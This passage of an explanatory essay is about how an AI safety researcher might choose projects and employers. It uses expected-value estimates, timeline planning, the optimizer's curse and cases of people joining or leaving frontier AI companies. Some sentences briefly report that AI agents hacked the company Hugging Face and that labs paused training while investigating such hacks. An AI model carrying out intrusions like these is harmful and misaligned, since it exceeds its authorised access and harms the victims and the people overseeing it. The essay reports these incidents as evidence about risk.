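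The estimates for safety projects are also products, so the argument applies to them. But net value also involves subtraction, and if a project does more harm than good, multiplying its effects increases the net harm. If Q's benefit were only 30, its net value would be (30 − 36) × 0.5 = −3, and effects ten times as large would make it −30. A researcher should therefore check that a project does more good than harm before trying to increase its effects.

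Kwa thinks good judgement matters more than long hours. If output is proportional to time, someone who works 60 percent of the hours has 60 percent of the impact, while someone who misses one large factor may have less than 10 percent. A commenter replied that working harder often increases impact more than proportionally, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made billions from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. A comment posted after the collapse said that the case for good judgement had aged well.

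By the same argument, researching one's options is more worthwhile when they may differ greatly in impact. Kwa suggests that Ana spend a year working out whether she is suited to founding a charity, but not a year choosing between two careers with similar impact. If P and R really differ by only 2 microdooms, knowing which is better adds at most 2 microdooms to the researcher's impact, about as much as five weeks of work on R.

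### Choosing a plan when AGI's arrival date is uncertain

The best project may depend on when AGI arrives. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* takes its title from "argmax", the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. It advises newcomers to:

1. write down how likely they think AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042;
2. make the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date;
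3. estimate how much each plan would lower the probability of doom;
4. work towards the plan with the highest impact, weighted by the probability of its date.

The post was a response to people who came to expect AGI soon and immediately dropped everything to do safety research, often without the skills to contribute much in time. One commenter gave the example of someone who thinks AGI is seven times as likely to come early as late, but who would have eight times as much impact if it comes late. That person should prepare for late AGI, though the commenter worried that it would be hard to keep preparing for a future one doesn't expect.

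Taken literally, the steps have a flaw, because they give each plan credit only for the date it was made for. These invented figures use later dates:

| Plan | AGI in 2028 (30 percent) | AGI in 2033 (40 percent) | AGI in 2043 (30 percent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join an existing project now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Do a doctorate, then research | 0 | 30 | 35 | 22.5 |
| Slowly build a new research field | 0 | 5 | 50 | 17 |

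Matching each plan with its own date gives 0.3 × 20 = 6 for joining a project, 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the doctorate and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for the new field. The new field ranks first even though it has the lowest expected value across all three dates, so a researcher should fill in the whole table. The post suggests that people who dislike risk combine parts of several plans, so that they have some impact whenever AGI arrives.

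Commenters raised other problems:

- **Crowding.** One researcher among 300 is more useful than one among 1,500. On the logarithmic curve used earlier for careers, the difference is a factor of five, which is a reason to start before the field grows.
- **Experience.** Some people contribute within their first year, so newcomers may overestimate how much training they need.
- **Teams.** The plan with the greatest impact may be to join a group, or to explain a failed project so that a hundred other groups can avoid the same mistake. Someone who looks only for the largest individual contribution will miss both.
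- **Personal fit.** A doctorate can be lonely and unproductive, so people should try an internship or a small research project first.
- **Information.** A plan made as if the date were certain gives no credit for learning more about the date, or about one's own abilities.

The objections about teams, fit and information are reasons to estimate impact better, but they don't undermine the advice to choose the plan with the highest estimate. Crowding is a harder problem because it makes a plan's value depend on how many other people choose it.

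### One person's choice and the whole field's

Suppose ten researchers all have the same estimates for P, Q and R. On each project, the second person adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on. If all ten choose R, they avert 59 microdooms. If four choose R, four choose P and two choose Q, they avert 97. The field does much better when some people work on P and Q, even though everyone agrees that R is best for one person working alone.

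Gavin and Jan make this argument about effective altruism as a whole in *We can do better than argmax*. They think putting everything into the top option overcrowds it, leaves nobody to explore new options, and encourages people to switch whenever the ranking changes slightly. They know of people who lost years by switching. In the running example, a fall in R's share from 0.8 to 0.7 would be enough to move everyone from R to P.

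They propose that a community spread its people by something like softmax, a formula that turns values into shares. If project *i* has value *vᵢ*, its share of the people is:

**share of project *i* = exp(*vᵢ* / *T*) / sum of exp(*vⱼ* / *T*) over all projects**

*T*, the "temperature", is high when people know little and falls as they learn. At a temperature of 5, R gets 53 percent of the people, P gets 36 percent and Q gets 11 percent. At a temperature of 1, R gets 88 percent, P gets 12 percent and Q gets almost nobody. At a very high temperature, each project gets about a third.

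Individuals may still be right to choose their best option. If the ten researchers choose one after another, and each picks the project where one more person adds the most, they arrive at the same split of four, four and two. Gavin and Jan accept that perfectly informed and coordinated people could get all the advantages of spreading out by maximising. But they argue that real people can't do the calculation well, so they copy a few central rankings, such as the one by 80,000 Hours, and adjust them slightly for personal fit.

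A researcher should therefore estimate the value of adding herself to a project, given who is already working on it. When nobody knows enough to do this, softmax is a rough substitute. It won't necessarily produce the best spread of people across projects, and if people keep using it, a few will still choose Q even after everyone has learned that Q is worse.

How widely the field should spread its effort also depends on how much projects differ in impact. Gavin and Jan concede that backing only the top option does less damage when a few options are far better than the rest. They contrast this with Covid policy, where they think the countries that did well carried out many measures competently and no single measure was decisive. Kwa's multipliers therefore support concentration if people know which project is exceptional, but are otherwise a reason to try many projects and find out.

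The same argument applies to when AGI will arrive. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* recommends work that would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as work for the next 10 years. But covering every possibility equally is not necessarily best. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* models how to divide effort among possible futures, and concludes that an even split is useful mainly because it limits regret, since some effort will have gone into whichever future occurs.

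### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon questioned whether people can maximise at all. In his example from *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, someone selling a house must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until one finds a good enough option.

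People's standards for what is good enough change with experience. Simon (1978) explains in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that these standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He thought this might lead to the best possible choices in the long run, once the resources spent on searching are counted.

The house seller's acceptance price serves the same purpose as Weitzman's reservation price, but the seller reaches it differently. Simon also calculated the ideal acceptance price, which requires the seller to know the probability of every future offer. A seller who doesn't know these probabilities can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. A safety researcher is usually in the same position, because nobody can tell her the probability that an uninvestigated idea is worth 100 microdooms.

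If she accepts any project worth at least 15 and looks at P first, she takes P. She loses 2 microdooms compared with R, but saves the work of estimating Q and R. Satisficing loses more value when a few projects are much better than the rest. In the earlier case where one idea in 20 is worth 210, there is a 60 percent chance that the first ten ideas she looks at are all worth 10. If she then lowers her standard to 10, she will probably never find the exceptional one.

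Simon also described two ways to satisfice. People can find the best solution to a simplified version of their problem, which looks like maximising, or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic version. The comparison of P, Q and R takes the first approach, since it reduces every effect to a few numbers. A researcher who instead asks experienced colleagues which projects seem promising takes the second. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

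### When maximising does harm

Simon worried that maximising is impractical. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thinks it can also be dangerous. He argues in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone unsure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists are not sure what the right thing is. Some think that the more people live in the distant future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite.

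Someone who maximises a best guess may also decide that the guess justifies exaggerating an argument or breaking a promise. Karnofsky thought that if even a fifth of effective altruists reasoned like this, the others would trust each other less and might start to behave worse themselves. He thought most effective altruists avoided these dangers because they were moderate people with a mixture of values, not because their principles protected them.

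A maximiser can reply that being honest and keeping promises usually lead to better results, so anyone who maximises correctly will be honest. Karnofsky agreed that the behaviour he feared would probably be bad by the maximiser's own standard. But he doubted that this argument would convince everyone, and a minority who rejected it could do a lot of damage. Encouraging many people to maximise a goal can therefore make it harder to achieve, even if the goal is right.

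Other defences appear in the comments on *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. One commenter thought most people feel pressure to be too moderate, because they want to be liked, live normal lives and avoid seeming strange. The commenter also suggested that uncertainty about what is good makes maximising safer, since it leads people to hedge and to avoid alienating others who might correct them. Sempere thought better estimates could solve some of the problems, and that people should follow expected-value calculations once these are good enough. Another commenter asked how anyone would know when they were good enough.

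Someone who works on optimisation suggested preferring actions that still turn out well if some assumptions are wrong. If the acceleration harms of all three projects are twice as large as estimated, P and R tie at 16 microdooms. If the harms are three times as large, P is worth 14, R is worth 12 and Q is worth −24. A researcher who wants the best result in that bad case should choose P, but she still has to decide how bad a case to prepare for.

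The reply that one should maximise correctly is logically sound, but following it takes more precision than these estimates have. Suppose the researcher has promised colleagues that she will finish P. R's advantage is 2 microdooms, but estimates of P's benefit are typically off by a factor of about five. Breaking the promise would also reduce trust in her, which the calculation leaves out, so she should finish P. If a trial had shown that she could solve S, the advantage would be 42 microdooms, and she would have a good reason to ask her colleagues to release her from the promise.

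## Working inside or outside a frontier AI company

The researcher could also build P, the monitoring method, as an employee of a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. There she could test the method on unreleased models and persuade colleagues to use it. But the company would benefit from having her, and she may think it makes the world more dangerous. She has to estimate:

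- whether the world is better off because the company exists;
- whether her own work there would do more good than harm;
- whether it would do more good than the best thing she could do elsewhere.

Suppose P's benefit doubles to 80 microdooms at the company, because the method is more likely to work and to be used. Its acceleration harm rises from 4 to 10. Its share falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the company's safety team might build something similar without her. The project is then worth (80 − 10) × 0.4 = 28 microdooms, compared with 20 for R, her best option outside.

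She would also help the company in ways that have nothing to do with P, for example by attracting recruits and improving its reputation. If this adds one part in 5,000 to whatever the company does, good or bad, then:

**value of the job = 28 + company's net value / 5,000**

| Company's effect on the probability of catastrophe | Company's net value (microdooms) | Value of the job | Compared with R |
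|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 30 | 10 better |
| Raises it by 2 points | −20,000 | 24 | 4 better |
| Raises it by 5 points | −50,000 | 18 | 2 worse |
| Raises it by 15 points | −150,000 | −2 | 22 worse |

She could therefore be right to join a company that she wishes did not exist. If the company raises the risk by 5 points, her job still does good, but R does more. A job also isn't worth taking just because the company is good. If a company lowers the risk by a point, a marketing job there whose only effect is the same one part in 5,000 is worth 2 microdooms, 18 less than R.

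### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for a job at Anthropic helping to write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He explained the decision in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world. A leading AI company is well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example for competitors and support regulation. He considered Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and thought they outweighed its part in speeding up AI and intensifying competition. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he was less sure of his conclusion than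 he wanted to be. He was also wary of counting on Anthropic to take good actions that would cripple it commercially.

He did not treat the company's overall value as decisive, because he knew people who did good safety work at institutions he trusted less. He granted that employees should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever their employer does, but one person's work can have an opposite effect that outweighs this contribution. He did not try to settle the separate question of whether working for a harmful institution is morally permissible, even when the results are good, though he had a fairly strong intuition that it was right for some people he knew.

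Carlsmith also raised an objection to his particular job, that writing better instructions for AI systems will not help much if most of the danger comes from systems that disobey them. He gave this some weight, but replied that an obedient system can still cause a catastrophe by following flawed instructions, that much behaviour falls somewhere between obedience and defiance, and that the instructions also affect how people can misuse AI.

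Much of his doubt was about what he could do elsewhere, and he chose not to publish the details, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was. He thought the work suited his skills, and he expected to learn a lot about how companies develop AI even if he soon left. The job was partly an experiment, like the month's trial of option S. One reader objected that he had overlooked the option of opposing the companies, as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another thought he had simply weighed the objections differently.

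Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite thinking that the technology had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could be responsible. He believed that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it anyway. He wanted governments and companies to coordinate so that nobody built it yet. He thought Anthropic might someday have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. He could believe all this and still consistently take the job, because turning it down would not have stopped Anthropic.

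### Equity, speech and changed views

Carlsmith's pay included shares in Anthropic. If delaying a model would lower the company's value by 10 percent, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 by persuading the company to delay it. A reader objected that someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

An Anthropic employee replied that their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues, status and a secure job were stronger sources of bias. Other readers answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, and that having other biases is no reason to accept this one. One commenter saw an advantage in holding shares, because an employee who calls for a costly safety measure may persuade colleagues more easily if it costs the employee money too.

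Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. He decided to accept them for now and to reconsider as his role changed. The money would let him donate more, and he openly gave weight to his family, his security and his freedom to fund his own projects. He also worried that if only safety staff were expected to refuse shares, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs and attract fewer people, unless companies made up the difference in cash. The reader's objection is most persuasive for people who help decide whether to release a model, and less so for a junior researcher whose results other people check.

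He negotiated terms for his public writing before he joined. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps its communications staff informally updated. He expected some informal pressure, and said he would treat being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

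He planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, to limit his colleagues' influence on his beliefs. He had also published many of his main views before joining, so readers can compare his later views with them. He left open the possibility of moving closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something that justified it.

A researcher can include such costs in the estimate. If her public writing averts 10 microdooms a year and the job would halve that, the job is worth 5 microdooms less. In the example, the job's advantage over R at a company that raises the risk by 2 points would fall from 4 to −1.

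### Why others left

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit that made the time-horizon graph. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an equally severe incident. He did not argue that his research at Anthropic had done harm, or that the company was worse than its competitors.

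Benton thought that even holding AI progress to its current pace could help, and that engineers could build the tools needed to do it. The obstacles were a lack of political will and the risk that companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to restrain themselves. He doubted that political will would appear while the public could not see what was happening inside the companies, so he went to work on independent assessments. His disagreement with Carlsmith may be about where one more person is most useful rather than about Anthropic's value.

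Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is a different case, because his job in pretraining was to make models more capable. Coxon wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had accepted a race because they trusted nobody else to win it. He was optimistic about agreements between companies, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to corners being cut.

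By leaving, Coxon stopped contributing to faster AI progress and gave up little safety research, whereas a safety researcher who leaves gives up more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two of Anthropic's safety leads publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A high estimate of the danger therefore does not by itself explain who leaves and who stays.

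Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence was good for the world. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argued that Anthropic had sped up AI by advancing the most capable models, giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He also thought its distrust of competitors and of China had made cooperation harder. He credited it with doing alignment research, delaying its next large training run, and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

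Zarkesh's criticism bears on Carlsmith's imagined world without Anthropic. How bad that world looks depends on whether OpenAI and Google are reckless or nearly as careful as Anthropic. Zarkesh thought Anthropic's staff had an incentive to think badly of competitors, because their justification for racing depended on it. He changed his mind about those competitors after hundreds of conversations outside the company. The people he met there may have their own biases, but a researcher considering a job can have the same conversations before accepting it.

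In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, asked all safety-minded employees of frontier companies to consider leaving. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the argument that one country or company has to win because only it will behave well, as he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

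Bengio suggested working instead at organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he said it lacked time and people. He is recruiting for his own organisation, as the companies are for theirs. But if he is right about the shortage, the work a newcomer does there is less likely to get done without them.

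Bengio doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, so his case relies heavily on nonprofits developing safer AI. Benton instead expects better information about the companies to help create the political will for restraint. Someone who doubts that either will happen has less reason to leave a frontier company.

### Advice for different jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) bases its advice mainly on the type of job. The organisation last revised the guide substantially in August 2024.

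| Type of work | Advice |
|---|---|
| Alignment research, safety policies, some governance work, information security | Consider it, even if the company as a whole makes things more dangerous |
| Operations that help a safety team work with the rest of the company | Often helpful |
| Making models more powerful | Avoid it unless you trust the company enough to feel very good about helping it succeed |
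| Sales, marketing, fundraising, communications and most other business roles | The same as for making models more powerful |

Protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whichever company owns it, but public relations work is only as good as the company it promotes. The guide rejects the excuse that someone else would do harmful work anyway, partly because companies that pay such high salaries are probably short of talent.

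One part of the advice is out of date. The guide describes work done after pretraining as less likely to speed up progress towards the most powerful systems. Reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining, has since brought large gains in coding and mathematics. A researcher who joins a team doing this work should not assume that it has little effect on capabilities.

80,000 Hours advises people who join a frontier AI company to keep friends outside it, save enough money to quit, and notice if their job changes. It had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try other roles instead. It also says that hoping to change a company's culture should not be a main reason to join. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) is more encouraging to people who already work at a frontier AI company, and describes their influence as rare and possibly short-lived.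 One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. Its other two examples are people who left OpenAI, one to join the UK's AI Security Institute and the other to start a forecasting group. Because both left, their careers are evidence that experience inside a company is useful, but not that staying is useful.

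Some people advise against every job at a frontier company, including safety research. They think most of this research makes the next model easier to sell or justify and leaves the hardest alignment problems unsolved. To change the company's direction, a new employee would have to reach a senior position without adopting the company's outlook, then oppose its financial interests and survive the backlash. They also see little promise in taking a job to expose wrongdoing, because the most important information goes to senior staff, the warning signs may be ambiguous, and an employee can usually blow the whistle only once. They recommend policy work or independent research instead.

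These are good reasons to use low estimates of influence, but they do not show that every safety job does net harm. In the example, the job would be harmful only if the company raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 14 percentage points, although R would be the better choice if the increase were more than 4 points.

Refusing all jobs at frontier AI companies is easier to defend as a policy for many people than as one person's choice. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might realise that it needs to restrict the companies' work. A company can replace one researcher much more easily than several hundred. But if everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses to work there, the companies lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision.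 The policy works only if outside pressure more than makes up for that loss.

### Access, acceleration, influence and outside pressure

AI companies justify employing safety researchers by arguing that people who understand the risks should help build the most capable systems. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was founded on the premise that the world would be better off if such people developed AGI and were willing to make major sacrifices for safety. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better. However, these models can do more damage when they go wrong.

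Nearly everyone agrees that employees have better access to models, computing power and information, but people disagree about how much this improves their research. P's benefit doubles inside the company only because we assumed that access makes the method more likely to succeed. If an outside evaluator could get nearly the same access, most of that advantage would disappear. Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators, so a researcher should ask what access each employer could give her.

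The harm from strengthening the company is harder to estimate. A well-known safety researcher may attract talented colleagues and make officials trust the company more, so one part in 5,000 could be too low. At one part in 1,000, joining a company that raises the risk by 2 points would do 20 microdooms of harm, reducing the job's net value from 24 to 8. Carlsmith accepted a related downside when he joined Anthropic, which already employed a large share of the field's talent. He published his disagreements with the company to try to limit any misplaced trust his decision might create.

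Any estimate of an employee's influence depends mostly on small probabilities. If an employee has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing a decision, and the change would reduce risk by one percentage point, the expected benefit is 10 microdooms, which is enough to decide between the job and R. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected benefit is 1 microdoom. Nobody can measure an individual's chance precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

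There is better evidence about employees acting together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the tools to slow down automated AI research, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan reports that the companies later paused some training partly in response. But they were also investigating the hacks by their own models, and that might have led to a pause without the letter. And OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that in October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired disputed their dismissals and warned of a chilling effect on other employees. Employees can evidently get a company's attention, but it is less clear how much they can make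 it give up.

Coxon's resignation is the best recent evidence for pressure from outside. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives added to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced a bill that month, but it has not become law.

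Another researcher's resignation would probably have less effect. Earlier warnings had mostly gone unnoticed outside the AI community. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributes the reaction to Coxon's warning to its timing, after the Hugging Face hack and AI's recent breakthroughs had made the public readier to listen. The warning also carried weight because Coxon had worked at two of the companies he criticised. Someone who joins a company may therefore gain influence that she can use only by leaving, though shares, friendships and confidentiality agreements may keep her there or keep her quiet.

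## How the estimates go wrong, and what to do when the sign is unknown

In the running example, project R, the audit tool, has the highest estimated net value at 20 microdooms, compared with 18 for P and 12 for Q. Every estimate contains some error, and a project is more likely to rank first if its value is overestimated. R's estimate is therefore probably too high, even if the researcher is impartial. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

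### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are equally good. Someone estimates the value of each, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. No single option's estimate is too high on average, but the highest of the three is. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size, then:

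**average excess of the highest of three estimates = 3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ**

The excess grows with the number of options, to 1.54σ for ten and 2.04σ for thirty. If every project is really worth 10 microdooms and σ is 5, the highest of three estimates will average 14.2, and the highest of ten 17.7. A researcher who keeps looking for better ideas will therefore see her best estimate rise even if none of the new ideas is better.

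Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54σ, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.21σ and the choice is right 92 percent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which reported 0.22σ and 0.05σ because of a simulation mistake and so made the curse look much milder.

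Shared errors also reduce the excess. If the estimates for P, Q and R all rest on the same guess about the danger of AI, a mistake in that guess raises or lowers all three, so it doesn't change which comes first. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the excess for three equally good options falls by half, to 0.42σ.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be reasonable despite the curse. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the mistake is expecting the option to turn out as well as estimated. A reader's comment compares this to the winner's curse in contract bidding, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. The post also covers plans that contain later choices. If a researcher values a plan by assuming that she will take the better-looking of two options at each stage, every stage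 adds upward error, which is 0.56σ if the two options are equally good.

The yardstick is the highest net value on the list, so it is inflated too. Suppose the researcher has already promised to do P, and all three projects are equally good. On average, P's estimate is right but the highest estimate is 0.85σ too high, so P seems to fall short by 0.85σ when its true shortfall is zero. The estimated shortfall can also be too low, because the project with the highest estimate gets a shortfall of zero even if another project is better.

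### Pulling estimates towards the typical value

Shrinkage corrects for the curse by pulling each estimate towards what is typical of similar projects. Karnofsky illustrated it with beer ratings in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). At the time, the website BeerAdvocate treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with ten five-star reviews scored 4.33, while a beer with a hundred scored 4.88. A few perfect reviews are weak evidence that a beer is exceptional, so the formula keeps its score closer to the average until more reviews come in.

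Research projects don't have review counts, but the researcher can guess how large the error in each estimate is. She also needs a prior, meaning the range of values she would expect from a project of this kind before looking at its details. If both follow bell curves, the correction is:

**adjusted estimate = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)**

***w* = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)**

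The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which barely moves, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which moves nearly all the way to the prior mean. Karnofsky used an equivalent formula that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out for him.

Suppose similar projects are worth 10 microdooms on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The estimates for P and Q have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The error for R has a standard deviation of 10, because few people have built anything like it, so the researcher has little to compare it with.

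| Project | Original estimate | Error standard deviation | Weight *w* | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: monitoring method | 18 | 5 | 25 / 50 = 0.5 | 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 |
| Q: capabilities test | 12 | 5 | 25 / 50 = 0.5 | 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 |
| R: audit tool | 20 | 10 | 25 / 125 = 0.2 | 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 |

P now ranks above R. The yardstick falls from 20 to 14, and R has a shortfall of 2. The choice is still close, because on these assumptions P has only a 64 percent chance of really being better than R.

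A flat discount would have left R in front, since cutting all three estimates in half gives 9, 6 and 10. Karnofsky had seen people make such cuts when an estimate looked too optimistic, and he objected that the size of the cut had no clear connection to how weak the estimate was. Shrinkage changes the order because R's estimate is noisier than P's. If all three were equally noisy, it would bring them closer together without changing their order.

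R would return to first place if the standard deviation of its error were below about 6. The researcher could reduce the error that far by collecting more estimates. If three other people also estimated 20, with independent errors as large as hers, the average of the four would have an error with a standard deviation of 5, and R's adjusted estimate would rise to 15. Four estimates from colleagues who have discussed R with each other would provide much less evidence.

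### What counts as typical

The correction's accuracy depends on the prior's. With a prior mean of 0 instead of 10, the adjusted estimates are 9 for P, 6 for Q and 4 for R, so R, the audit tool, drops to last place. With a prior mean above about 17, R comes first again.

BeerAdvocate could calculate its average from millions of reviews. Karnofsky could not say whether to compare a charity that treats parasitic worms with other deworming charities, all health charities, all charities or all attempts to do good, and he didn't have an average for any of these groups. R could likewise be compared with software tools for evaluators, AI safety projects or research projects in general, and nobody has measured the typical value of any of these in microdooms.

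The assumed spread in cost-effectiveness matters as much as the average. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, took an estimate that some charities save a life for $100 and supposed that a charity this effective was better than 95 percent of those doing the same work. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95 percent differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, or for $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Barry thought that a disagreement about the spread explained why GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended different charities.

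Karnofsky's main target was the view that a rough estimate can be taken at face value as long as it is as likely to be too low as too high. He tested this on an extreme case known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get them. Suppose a person's actions usually have a value near 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The stranger's claim implies a value of *X* for paying him, but it is so unreliable that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The adjusted value is then:

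***X* / (*X*² + 1)**

For *X* = 10 this is about 0.1, and for *X* = 1,000 it is about 0.001, so a larger threat is a weaker reason to pay. Someone who instead assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless gets 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as the stranger names larger numbers.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment that people should adjust for what is typical, but thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like this. His objection matters for research if a few projects do most of the good. In the earlier example, 19 ideas in 20 are worth 10 microdooms and the other is worth 210. If estimates have an error of 50 and the researcher gets an estimate of 210, the idea is almost certainly the exceptional one, and its expected value is 209. The bell-curve formula, given the same mean and variance, shrinks it to 102, which is far too low. If the estimate is 60,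 the idea is almost certainly ordinary and worth about 10, but the formula gives 37, which is too high.

Karnofsky concluded that formal adjustments are usually too hard to do well. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others argue with it, because a formula that anyone can check may leave out most of what he knows. He admitted that trusting intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Ord replied that these are objections to calculating expected value badly, not to choosing the option with the highest expected value. They disagree less about the goal than about whether a person's numbers or instincts are more reliable. In the running example, the researcher can at least see from the numbers that P's lead depends on R's estimate being much noisier, and can try to check whether it is.

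### Errors that shrinkage does not fix

Shrinkage works on errors that are zero on average, so it doesn't correct for an effect that everyone has forgotten. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2020) described in a talk how GiveWell's estimates for a charity that distributes malaria nets changed. In 2012 they included little besides deaths of children under five. By 2020 they also included non-fatal illness, stillbirths and savings on treatment, which make the nets look better, and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide and people's loss of immunity to malaria, which make them look worse.

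If P's estimate leaves out a harm of 6 microdooms, the adjusted figure is still 3 microdooms too high, because P's estimate has a weight of one half. If the researcher also took her prior from other projects whose estimates leave out the same harm, the adjusted figure is 6 microdooms too high.

Treating connected factors as independent can cause even larger errors. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host Rob Wiblin found a good outcome hard to believe because humanity would have to avoid several disasters, including misaligned AI, misuse and power grabs. Part of Karnofsky's reply was that AI systems of roughly human ability could help with all of these problems if they were cooperative enough. Suppose there are five dangers, and the chance of surviving each is 50 percent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving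 all five is 3 percent. But suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance of getting AI help, and that the chance of surviving each danger is 90 percent with help and 10 percent without it. The chance of surviving any one danger is still 50 percent, but the chance of surviving all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 percent, which is nearly ten times as high.

Motivated reasoning, or reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, biases estimates of many factors in the same direction. A researcher who is 20 percent too optimistic about each of five factors will overestimate their product by a factor of 2.5. Krueger's suspicion of convenient views about advancing AI reflected this kind of worry. One forum commenter who had spent a lot of time on AI safety suspected that people in this position, the commenter included, were biased towards thinking the work does more good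 than harm.

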